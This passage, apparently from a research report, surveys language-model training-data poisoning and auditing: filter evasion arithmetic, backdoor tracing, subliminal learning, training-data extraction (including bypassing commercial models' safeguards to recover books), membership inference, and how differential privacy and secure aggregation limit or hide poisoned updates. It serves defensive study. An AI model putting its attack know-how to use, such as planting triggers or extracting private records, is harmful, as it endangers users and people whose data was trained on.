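Reading a random 100 conversations works only when poison is common. At web scale it can be extraordinarily rare. Suppose that a training set contains a billion documents and that 250 of them are poisoned, the number that sufficed for the simple backdoor planted by Souly and colleagues. The chance that a randomly chosen document is poisoned is

p = 250 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.00000025.

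The chance of missing all the poison in n random documents is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one poisoned document, this must fall to 0.05, which gives

n ≈ 3 ÷ p ≈ 12 million.

A person who read one document a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about a century to finish. They also might not recognise a poisoned document when they read it, especially if it looked like an ordinary page about drug doses.

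Provenance records could reduce the number of documents an auditor has to read. If other evidence pointed to one supplier, and the records correctly showed which million documents it had provided, the auditor would need to read only about 12,000 of them to have the same chance of finding a poisoned one. This assumes that all 250 poisoned documents came from that supplier.

A computer can read everything, so for automated filters the problem is error and not time. Imagine a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents. To get 250 past it, an attacker must plant

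250 ÷ 0.001 = 250,000 documents.

Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation in tokens. They assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each are enough, or about 287,000 tokens in all. An attacker facing the same filter would then need to plant 287 million tokens, which is again 250,000 documents. They put this at 0.00029% of the training text, compared with 0.025% for 250,000 documents in a billion. Their percentage is smaller because they assume a much larger training set of 100 trillion tokens, or about 87 billion documents of that length.

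Banerjee and Aarne conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters let through enough poison to compromise a model. That is true if the attacker can supply 250,000 documents, but many attackers would find that very hard. Somebody planting comments on web pages at the success rate estimated by Graf and colleagues would have to try about 190 million pages instead of 190,000, and would be much more likely to attract attention. An insider could bypass the filter and would not need to supply so many documents.

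The calculation also assumes that every poisoned document has the same independent chance of passing the filter. An attacker who can test drafts against the filter could plant only those that pass, and might then need no more than 250.

False alarms are a problem for the developer. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents, it will discard a million of them from a training set of a billion. If only 250 documents are poisoned, the filter will flag about 4,000 clean documents for every poisoned one, so nobody could review all the flagged documents by hand.

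### Tracing bad behaviour to its source

An investigator who has seen a model misbehave has an advantage over one who doesn't know what to look for. Banerjee and Aarne list this kind of targeted search among the most important open problems in auditing data, and consider it more tractable than filtering out every possible poison in advance. Researchers have developed several methods for it, with different requirements.

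Influence methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. The direct way to find out would be to remove the example, train the model again and compare the results, but nobody can afford to do that a billion times. Influence methods approximate the answer from the finished model:

influence of example z on output o ≈ g(o) · H⁻¹g(z).

The term g(z) is the direction the parameters would have to move to make the training example more probable, and g(o) is the corresponding direction for the output under investigation. If the two directions agree, training on the example made the output more likely. The term H⁻¹ adjusts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each parameter. The calculation requires the parameters, the training data and a lot of computing power.

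In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang and colleagues at Google tested an improved method for tracing factual statements to training examples, using a model with 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens of training text. Of the methods they compared, theirs was best at finding examples that had influenced the model's answers, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact in question. An investigator would therefore want to use both, because the text that most resembles a bad answer may not have caused it.

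Poison traceback was built specifically to investigate attacks. *Poison Forensics* (Shan et al., 2022) starts from a single incident in which a poisoned model misclassified an input. Its tool groups the training examples by their effect on the model's parameters, then approximately removes one group's effect and checks whether the attack still works. If it does, the tool rules that group out. It repeats this with smaller and smaller groups until only the suspected poison remains. Across six types of attack, at least 98.4% of the examples it identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples.

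Those results are excellent, but they come from image classifiers and malware detectors trained on far less data than a language model. The method also needs the complete training data and a confirmed incident, so it cannot help with a backdoor that nobody has yet triggered.

OLMoTrace, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2025, is much simpler and already works on trillions of tokens. A user selects an answer from one of the institute's Olmo models, and within seconds the tool displays training documents that contain the same strings of words. It needs an index of the whole training set but not the model's parameters. Because it looks for exact matches, the passages it displays are in the data, but a match does not show that the passage caused the answer. A common phrase may match thousands of harmless documents, and a model that has learned a false claim may express it in new words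 that match nothing.

All three approaches depend on the developer having kept the data. Forethought argues that AI companies should track everything that goes into training, in a way nobody can secretly alter, so that they can filter the data beforehand and consult it in later audits. Without such tracking, it expects audits of the finished model to be insufficient in the end. Forethought describes its note as rough, and the note is mainly about future systems far more capable than today's. But the argument also applies to the hospital's assistant, because even a perfect tracing method can't find the contractor's file once it has been deleted.

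### What outsiders found in LAION-5B

When training data is published, people the developer never thought to invite can search it. The clearest example concerns illegal content rather than poisoning. In 2022 the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion links to images with captions, which developers used to train image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained links to images of child sexual abuse.

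The dataset came with automatic scores for how likely each image was to be unsafe, and Thiel used them to narrow its five billion images to a shortlist. He then compared the shortlisted images with hashes of known abuse material, and child-protection specialists helped confirm the results. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, fewer than one in a million. Many links had already stopped working, so the original number was probably higher. LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 released a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed.

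No outsider could have done this with a private dataset. A person testing the image generators might have suspected that such pictures were in the training data, but could not have identified the links or had them removed. It is sometimes possible to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular record, but this evidence is much less certain. Publishing the dataset also caused serious harm, because it gave offenders a list of links to illegal images, and companies had already trained models on it by the time anyone reported the problem.

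Poisoned text would be harder to find than this material was. Thiel could compare images with a database of known examples, but no such database exists for the new documents an attacker writes.

### When the data looks harmless

Searching and filtering both rely on visible differences between poisoned and clean data, which a 2025 discovery called subliminal learning shows are not always present. Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers, and it developed the same preference, although the training data never mentioned owls. The same thing happened with harmful tendencies. In tests by Egler and colleagues, a dataset of this kind was the hardest of the eight attacks to detect, even for an agent that could read every line.

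Banerjee and Aarne explain that the effect occurs when both models derive from the same base model, because the numbers then carry traces that only a closely related model picks up. A person can't see the danger by reading the numbers, but a developer with a record of which model wrote them can recognize it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend that developers record the generating model for every synthetic example and take particular care with data written by the model they are training. A general list of the models used, such as the one OpenAI publishes for GPT-6 Astra, would not be enough to find and remove a particular model's output if that model later proved to be compromised.

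Data from an unrelated model is not necessarily safe either. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a poisoning attack that none of the data-level defences they tested could reliably remove. They advise developers to combine provenance with audits of both the data and the finished model.

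## What a deployed model reveals about its training data

A language model can reproduce some of the text it was trained on, so withholding the training set does not keep all of its contents secret. Anyone who can query the model may be able to recover such text, including personal details. Outsiders might also use the recovered text as evidence of what was in the training data when the developer will not disclose it.

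### Memorisation and extraction

A model has memorised a passage if it gives that exact wording an unusually high probability because the passage was in its training data. Extraction means getting the model to output the passage. In the usual test, a researcher takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with the other 50 word for word.

The length of the continuation matters because a good model can guess a short one that it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg et al., 2026) measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, a predecessor of Olmo 3 whose training data is also public. It compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data with 5,000 from entries written after the training cutoff. When the continuation was 10 tokens long, the model completed 7.5% of the training passages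 and about 1.8% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could have been guesses. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that was later found to be in the training data.

In 2021 a team led by Nicholas Carlini recovered names and phone numbers from the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and in 2023 researchers got ChatGPT to output passages of its training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models for memorised text from 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B produced nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when given the book's first few words.

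Commercial models have safeguards against this. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025, counting only long passages that matched almost word for word. In the best run for each model, they recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but the other two produced the text without a bypass. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. Most attempts on the eleven copyrighted books, though, recovered 10% or less. Newer models have since replaced all four.

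Memorised text is not always practical to extract. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later novel by the same author, which Llama 3.1 70B could not have seen. The model assigned passages covering 68.5% of the older book a higher probability than anything in the newer one except quotations, so these passages counted as memorised. But it would reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts. The least probable memorised passages would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. An auditor with the model's parameters can calculate these probabilities directly, whereas an ordinary user can only prompt the model repeatedly.

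Fine-tuning a model can bring out more of what it has memorised, though nobody has reliably measured how much. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced as much as 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts that some of the recovered passages run to hundreds of words but rejects the 85–90% figure, because the test counted matches of only five words, pooled 100 attempts at each excerpt, and used prompts containing detailed summaries of the text to be recovered. This criticism is convincing, because nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is due to chance without running the same test on books the models weren't trained on.

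Post-training data can leak too. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) found that certain prompts make OLMo 2 produce text resembling its post-training examples, much of it identical or very close to real ones. A company that buys such examples from a contractor and keeps them confidential may therefore reveal some of them by releasing a model trained on them.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

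Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. The answer can itself be sensitive. If a developer trained a model on a cancer clinic's letters, anyone who learns that a certain letter was among them also learns something about the patient.

The test relies on the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text. For a record x of T tokens,

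loss(x) = −(1/T) × the sum of log(probability given to each token).

A low loss alone proves little, because a nursery rhyme is easy to predict and a list of laboratory results is not. The useful comparison is with the loss to be expected if the record had not been in training:

score(x) = expected loss of x without training on it − actual loss of x.

If a patient's letter has a loss of 2.1 and the expected loss is 2.5, its score is the difference, 0.4, which is evidence that the letter was in the training data. Researchers estimate the expected loss with reference models, which they train in the same way but without the letter. They then choose a threshold and flag every record that scores above it.

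The true positive rate is the share of training records that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other records that it flags. Suppose that two tests each examine 1,000 training records and 1,000 others, with these invented results:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Training records flagged | 600 (60%) | 100 (10%) |
| Other records flagged | 400 (40%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Average accuracy | 60% | 55% |
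| Flags that are correct | 60% | 99% |

Test A has the better average accuracy, but Test B is far more dangerous to the 100 people it identifies, because it is almost never wrong about them. The difference grows when training records are rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 records were in training, Test A would flag 600 training records and 39,600 others, so only 1.5% of its flags would be correct. Test B would flag 100 training records and 99 others, so about half of its flags would be correct. For this reason, *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued that researchers should report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate. Most earlier tests did poorly by that standard.

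### How well the test works on language models

Many early successes at identifying training records came from faulty comparisons. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training records and articles from after 2023 as records the model hadn't trained on. According to *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026), a simple word-counting program could identify 94.7% of the older articles at a 5% false positive rate without using the model at all. *CheckMIABench* instead takes a model partway through training and compares text it has already processed with text it has yet to process, which the developer had shuffled together. On Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, none of six published tests ranked records significantly better than chance.

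Those tests did not use reference models, but Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 of them, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 for each test in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They reported the AUC, the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random outside record (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). When a model processed each record once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model. Training a small model on half as much data, with each record processed twice, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Records that were easy to extract were no easier to identify by membership inference, so a developer who finds no leak of one kind cannot rule out the other.

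In the most realistic experiment, reported in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran a 50-billion-token stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B. They sorted documents into 7,814 pairs of similar length, source and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. The Allen Institute's released model was a nearly ideal reference because it had gone through the same stage, with the same data in the same order but without the inserted documents.

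For 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, inserted once, the AUC was 0.767. But at a 1% false positive rate, the test identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents. If one in 500 of the documents tested had been in the training data, more than 99% of the flags would be wrong. Detection rates also varied widely by type of text. With a separate threshold for each source, the test identified 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of full scientific papers.

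The test detected papers more often when they were inserted more than once. It caught about 6% of papers inserted once and, in separate groups, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. The rates for repeated papers are rough because each is based on about 100 pairs, but the trend is clear, and it suggests that removing duplicates protects privacy as well as saving computing power. After Banaei and colleagues put both models through the full official post-training recipe, 89% of the average effect remained.

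### What an outsider can prove

Suppose that a hospital asks whether its assistant learned from tampered pages in a web archive, and the developer refuses to say. Membership inference looks like the natural tool, since the hospital has the pages and can query the model. (It would be no help in finding poison that nobody has yet identified.)

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, on particular data, argue that the hospital could never support an accusation this way. It would have to show that its test seldom accuses an innocent developer, and the relevant rate is

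false positive rate = probability that the test flags x when the model was trained without x.

Measuring this requires comparable models trained without the pages. The hospital cannot train them because it has neither the rest of the data nor the developer's methods, and it could not afford the computing power anyway.

Running the test on pages the developer cannot have used is an imperfect substitute. Pages written later differ in topic and vocabulary, so the model may predict them less well for reasons unrelated to training. Unpublished drafts are a closer match, but publication changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list. A model trained on none of her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than the rejected names, because its training data would include reviews, encyclopedia entries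 and fan pages about the books.

In a related result, Banaei and colleagues found that training a model on some scientific papers also made it better at predicting scientific papers they had never inserted. This improvement was nearly twice as large as the additional effect of inserting a particular paper. An investigator without well-matched outside documents could easily mistake this general improvement for evidence that the model had trained on a particular paper. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already warned that tests often wrongly flag records that closely resemble training records, and that an accused company could use this to discredit an auditor in court.

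Testing a whole collection gives much stronger evidence than testing one document, because small effects add up. In the OLMo 2 experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting training at a 5% false positive rate. The test needed 14 pairs with a reference model trained on the same data in a different order. Outsiders rarely have a reference model that close, and the test needed 87 pairs when the reference was an earlier published version of the model.

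Results are worse under realistic conditions. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three methods for judging whether a model had trained on a given dataset, and only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. One method did well when it could compare the dataset with similar text the model had not seen, but it gave false positives when the two sets of text differed. Suitable comparison text is hard to find. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) showed that even blog posts by the same author can differ enough to mislead the test, and proposed generating artificial posts for the comparison. Zarzecki and colleagues found that this approach failed on datasets of a few thousand texts, and concluded that statistical tests cannot yet replace open records of where data came from.

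Extraction can provide better proof. Zhang and colleagues accept a long, distinctive passage reproduced word for word as sound evidence, provided that the prompt did not supply it. To test the claim that Pliny's jailbreaks were in DeepSeek R1's training data, an investigator could run the model without web search and see whether it completes a long jailbreak from the opening words. If it did, that would show that the text was in the data, though not which website it came from. Failure would be only weak evidence that the text was absent, since models do not memorise most of what they process.

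### Markers placed in advance

A data owner who prepares before publishing can solve the problem of the missing comparison. The owner generates, say, 1,000 random strings, picks one at random, hides it in a web page and keeps the other 999 private. Later the owner measures the model's loss on all 1,000. If the developer never used the page, nothing in the training distinguishes the published string from the rest, so it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. In general, if there are N strings and the owner claims success whenever the published one ranks among the top k,

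false positive rate ≤ k/N.

Nobody needs to train another model. But the guarantee depends on choosing the string at random and on the string not influencing anything else in the training data, so meaningless text works better than a memorable phrase.

Watermarks apply the same idea to wording. The owner picks a secret random list of words, uses them more often when generating or rewriting a text, and later checks whether the model also uses them unusually often. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected this when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. But poets and news agencies may not want a computer to change their words.

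*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026, first released in October 2025) describes a way to mark a document by inserting invisible characters between its words, leaving the visible text unchanged. The characters form a "cue" in one part of the document and a "reply" in another. To test a model, the owner sends it text containing the cue and looks for the reply in its output. This requires only black-box access, whereas a test based on loss needs token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

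Li and colleagues fine-tuned two open models with 7 billion parameters on blogs, poems or news articles. In most cases, 40 of the 1,000 documents carried the mark. They ranked each mark against 99 unused ones and detected it in 29 of 30 combinations of mark, model and dataset (96.7%), so the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 83%. In more than 100,000 attempts, no reply to an unused mark appeared. They observed no false positives, but a comparison with 99 unused marks can guarantee only that the false-positive rate is at most 1%.

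These marks survived six standard procedures for cleaning web data, but a developer who knows about them can easily strip out the invisible characters. Rewriting the text with another model also tends to remove them, and developers already rewrite pages for other reasons. The experiments covered only fine-tuning, so the marks may not work in pretraining, where they would make up a far smaller share of the text. Someone could also copy marked text into another dataset, so a developer might have trained on it without visiting the owner's site.

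In principle, marks could help with tampering as well as copyright. If the maintainers of a public dataset put a different mark in each release and later found that one release was poisoned, a deployer could test whether its model had learned from that release. However, a cue and its reply are a harmless backdoor, with the cue as the trigger, so a developer who removes hidden characters to keep out poison will remove the marks too.

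### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

Membership inference and extraction become more effective when the attacker can also add to the training data. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on small models. The attacker adds examples that make the model's behaviour depend more on whether a target record was in the training data. Eight such examples, equal to 0.02% of a set of labelled pictures, raised the true positive rate of membership inference on a chosen picture from 7% to 59%, at a 0.1% false positive rate. In a language model, 64 added sentences reduced the typical number of guesses needed to find a secret six-digit number from 9,018 to 230.

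*Forget to Flourish* (2024) recounts how Feng and Tramèr later moved the tampering to an earlier stage, altering a pretrained model so that it would capture private data from any subsequent fine-tuning. A company that downloads such a model and trains it on customer records could expose those records even if nobody tampered with its own files.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan et al., 2026) introduces an attack that recovers secrets such as an identity number in a standard form. The attacker knows the form's layout and contributes training examples that make the model treat the true number as an isolated exception, which it then memorises. The attack recovered up to 86% of the targeted secrets from language models by adding data alone. To prepare the examples, the attacker needs a substitute model of the same design, which is easier to obtain when the target was built from a public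 model. Differential privacy, a limit on how much one record can change the result of training, stopped the model from producing the secrets directly, but an attacker who could see the model's loss could still pick the right number out of a list of candidates.

In the hospital example, the company might combine the contractor's 1,000 answers with confidential patient letters in one training run. Encryption and access controls would keep the contractor's staff from opening the letters, but a staff member could still write answers designed to make the model leak details from them, then query the finished assistant like any other user. To protect the letters, the company would also have to check the contractor's answers or keep those answers out of any training run that includes patient data.

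## How privacy techniques limit or hide tampering

A company that trains a model on patients' letters can use several techniques to protect the people in them. Some limit how much any one letter can change the model, which also limits the effect of a poisoned letter. Others hide the letters from the people running the training, which also hides any letters an attacker has altered.

### Differential privacy

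Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. Differential privacy limits how far the probability of any result can depend on a single record. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one record, and let S be any group of possible models, such as all those that recommend a dangerous dose when a question mentions a certain clinic. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

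P(D′ produces a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(D produces a model in S) + δ.

In differential privacy, epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can multiply the probability of a given training result, and delta (δ) is a small extra allowance. Smaller values give more privacy. The definition covers every possible record, including one written by an attacker.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy with DP-SGD, which modifies ordinary training. In ordinary training, the computer calculates a gradient for each example, which is a list of small changes to the parameters that would make the model fit that example better. It then applies the average for a batch of examples. Before averaging, DP-SGD shortens every gradient that exceeds a fixed length, which is called clipping. If the limit is 1, a poisoned example's gradient of length 50 shrinks to length 1, so the example can no longer outweigh dozens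 of ordinary ones. DP-SGD then adds enough random noise to mask most of what any one example contributes.

An attacker will usually alter more than one record. To find the limit for k records, imagine changing them one at a time. Let p₀ be the probability of S with clean data and pₖ the probability after k changes. Then

p₁ ≤ e^ε p₀ + δ,

p₂ ≤ e^ε p₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε) p₀ + (1 + e^ε) δ,

and after k steps

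pₖ ≤ e^(kε) p₀ + δ (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

This group bound grows exponentially. Suppose that ε is 1, δ is zero, and training on clean data has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the dangerous model:

| Altered records | Factor e^k | Highest chance the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.00027% |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 250 | about 4 × 10¹⁰⁸ | 100% |

In this example the bound becomes useless at 14 records. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses the same one-at-a-time argument to calculate the minimum number of records an attacker needs. When δ is zero, bringing the expected result τ times closer to the attacker's goal takes at least (ln τ)/ε records. With an ε of 1, the minimum for a thousandfold improvement is only seven records, though a real attack may need far more.

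The formal privacy guarantee of Google's VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, stops limiting tampering at 13 altered sequences. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, not for a person or a document. With these values, the δ term alone raises the upper bound on the probability of a behaviour to 46% for 12 altered sequences and above 100% for 13, however unlikely the behaviour would have been with clean data. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted averaged about 1,700 tokens, so one of average length would span at least two sequences. The VaultGemma training mix also included some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as separate. In the worst case, one poisoned document could therefore alter 14 sequences, enough to void the guarantee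 by itself.

The bound allows for the most effective attack that is mathematically possible, so it does not show that one document could actually poison VaultGemma. Sinha and colleagues tested memorisation, not poisoning. In the usual extraction test, the model did not complete any of about a million training passages, even approximately. Differential privacy also made the model less capable. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, against 39.8% for a Gemma 3 model of the same size trained without it. Its developers compare its usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

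### Experiments on private training

In practice, private training can resist more poison than the bound suggests. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) fine-tuned the open model Llama 3.2 3B to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted the meaningless word "cf" into some of the 67,349 training examples and gave those examples the attacker's chosen label. The table shows how often the word then produced that label in tests.

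| Poisoned examples | Ordinary training | Private training, ε = 8 | Private training, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training reduced accuracy on ordinary reviews from about 96% to 94% with an ε of 8, and to between 88% and 90% with an ε of 1.

Waheed and colleagues relate this pattern to the group bound, which it resembles only loosely. For 67 records, the bound allows a factor of about 10²⁹ when ε is 1 and about 10²³³ when ε is 8, so it cannot explain why the attack failed in both cases or why such a large change in ε made so little difference.

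Gradient clipping is a more likely explanation. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) found that clipping without noise, which is not differentially private, could sharply reduce the success of attacks that use a single poisoned example. Jagielski and Oprea likewise argue in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* that differential privacy is not itself the defence, and that much of its apparent success comes from the robustness of the underlying learning algorithms. A developer worried only about poisoning might therefore do better to clip gradients without adding noise, because noise reduces accuracy.

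In the film-review test, a simple filter limited the attack more consistently than private training did. Waheed and colleagues used a tool called ONION to delete words that a language model flagged as out of place. This held the attack's success to about 8% or less at every level of poisoning and lowered accuracy by roughly two points. However, the trigger word in this test, "cf", is easy to notice. The filter would probably do worse against an ordinary-looking trigger, such as the file path that Hu and colleagues used.

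Researchers can also calculate tighter limits for particular training methods. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) does this for DP-SGD and for a method that divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines the models' predictions by vote. With 100 parts, 20 altered records can change at most 20 votes. To guarantee that clean models outvote those trained on 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need more than 500 models, each trained on less than 0.2% of the data. The experiments used small images, and the calculation for DP-SGD requires training many models, which would take too much computation for a large language model.

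Differential privacy can also make an investigation harder. Microsoft's backdoor scanner relies on models repeating the examples that planted the backdoor, and differential privacy suppresses this memorisation. If an attacker planted enough examples to overcome the clipping and noise, the model might still repeat their shared trigger. But it would be less likely to repeat the distinctive wording of any one example, which could have helped an investigator trace that example to its source. This is a prediction, not an experimental result, but it gives developers who use differential privacy another reason to keep the training data.

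Customers of a training service cannot easily confirm that it trains privately. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes how a dishonest service could train privately on nearly every dataset but use ordinary training on any dataset containing a valid digital signature. An auditor who lacked the signing key and could only submit data and examine the results would have practically no chance of finding the exception.

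### Secure aggregation

Suppose three hospitals want to train a model together without pooling their patients' records. In federated learning, a server sends the current model to each hospital, which trains it on local records and returns only an update, meaning the changes to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates and sends out the improved model for another round. Updates can still reveal information about the records used to produce them, so the hospitals may also use secure aggregation, which lets the server compute the sum of the updates but hides each individual update from it.

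In a simple example, the model has only one parameter. Honest updates from hospitals A and B would raise it by 2 and 3, and a malicious update from someone at hospital C would raise it by 40. Each pair of hospitals secretly agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. A and B choose 17, A and C choose 58, and B and C choose 31.

| Hospital | True update | Masks | Number sent to the server |
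|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | + 17 + 58 | 77 |
| B | 3 | − 17 + 31 | 17 |
| C | 40 | − 58 − 31 | −49 |
| Sum | 45 | 0 | 45 |

The masks cancel, so the server gets the correct total of 45. It would have received the same total if every hospital had sent 15. Without the masks, the people running the server would have noticed that one update was more than ten times as large as the others and could have questioned hospital C. Real protocols mask every parameter, use far larger random numbers, and can still finish the sum if a participant loses its connection.

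*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) pointed out that secure aggregation makes an attack easier because the server cannot detect an abnormal update or trace it to a participant. The server also cannot check the training records for poison, because they never leave the participants.

The hospitals also have to trust the server with the finished model. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) notes that standard secure aggregation does not stop a dishonest server from changing the model after adding up the updates. Stronger protocols can verify the addition, but they still require a lot of computing resources for models with billions of parameters.

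### Proving that a hidden update is small

If nothing limits the size of an update, a participant can plant a backdoor by taking part in a single round. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers with 30 or 40 participants in each round. One attacker made the model misclassify chosen images, such as green cars as birds, by multiplying a malicious update by 30 in one test and 100 in the other. Limiting the size of updates defeated every version of this one-round attack that they tried.

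The server can enforce such a limit without seeing the updates. Each participant sends a commitment, a value that fixes the numbers in the update without revealing them. The participant also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that those numbers are within the limit and reveals nothing else about them. The server discards any update without a valid proof. In the example above, a limit of 5 would exclude hospital C's update of 40. Honest updates shrink as training progresses, so Lycklama and colleagues recommend resetting the limit each round, for instance to 1.5 times the median size.

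These proofs are practical for small models. In the protocol described in *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025), a participant needs about 1.1 seconds of computing and sends 166 kilobytes for an update of roughly 1,000 numbers. An update of roughly 16,000 numbers takes 15 seconds and 660 kilobytes. If computing time kept growing in proportion, an update of a million numbers would take about a quarter of an hour, and an update to every parameter of a 1-billion-parameter model would take more than ten days in every round. *Armadillo* excludes large language models from its scope.

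To save work, the server can check a random sample of the numbers, chosen after the participant has committed to all of them. If 1% of the numbers break the limit, a check of 500 would miss them all less than 1% of the time. An attacker who exceeded the limit in only a few places might escape detection, though Lycklama and colleagues think such an attack would be very difficult to design.

A valid proof shows that an update is small, but a small update can still do harm. Hospital C could send 4 in each of ten rounds instead of 40 in one. The success of this approach depends largely on what the honest participants' data contains. Lycklama and colleagues tested an attacker who sent updates within the limit in every round. When the target was a common kind of image, the attack's success rate stayed below 10%, because honest updates kept correcting the model. When the target was a rare kind,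 the model misread sevens written in the European style half the time after 75 rounds, and mistook Southwest Airlines planes for trucks half the time after 500. Honest participants had few or no such images, so little in their updates counteracted the attacker's. Adding an artificial trigger to common images made them vulnerable in the same way.

Lycklama and colleagues think such persistence is unlikely in practice, because a large service picks each round's participants at random from perhaps hundreds of thousands of devices. Three hospitals that take part in every round don't have the protection of random selection.

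Some protocols also test what an update does. *SLVR* (2025) uses secure computation to compare the accuracy the model would have on other participants' data after a hidden update with its accuracy in the previous round. This should catch an update that damages ordinary performance. It would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the test data, since testers would not think to include a trigger they don't know about.

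### De-identified data

De-identification removes or blurs details that could reveal who a person is. Some of those details are also provenance. Suppose that a hospital prepares this invented prescription record for training:

| Field | Original | De-identified | What an investigator can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Record 48213 | Removed | Compare the dose with the patient's chart |
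| Prescriber | Staff account 117 | Removed | See whether one account entered all the wrong doses |
| Place | Northgate clinic | Region only | Notice that the errors come from one clinic |
| Time | 14 March 2025, 02:10 | 2025 | Match the entry with login records |
| Drug and dose | Drug X, 50 mg | Unchanged | |

If an intruder had changed a dose in a patient's record from 5 mg to 50 mg, de-identification would keep the wrong dose and remove most of the evidence of tampering. De-identification also changes the file, so a hash or signature of the original would no longer match.

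A hospital can keep de-identified records traceable to the originals by giving each record a random code and storing the table that links codes to patients under separate control. It should also hash the files before and after de-identification and record which version of the software de-identified them. An investigator who finds a suspicious dose could then ask the hospital to look up the original. Whether the coded records still count as anonymous is a legal question.

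De-identification can also disrupt an attack. In the earlier example, the assistant gave a dangerous dose only when a question mentioned a certain clinic. If the software had replaced every clinic's name with the same placeholder before training, the model could not have learned to treat that clinic differently. The wrong doses would have been mixed with correct ones from other clinics, and might have caused occasional errors everywhere or none at all. An attacker could avoid this problem by choosing a drug name or an ordinary phrase as the trigger, since the software is not designed to remove either.

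### Synthetic data

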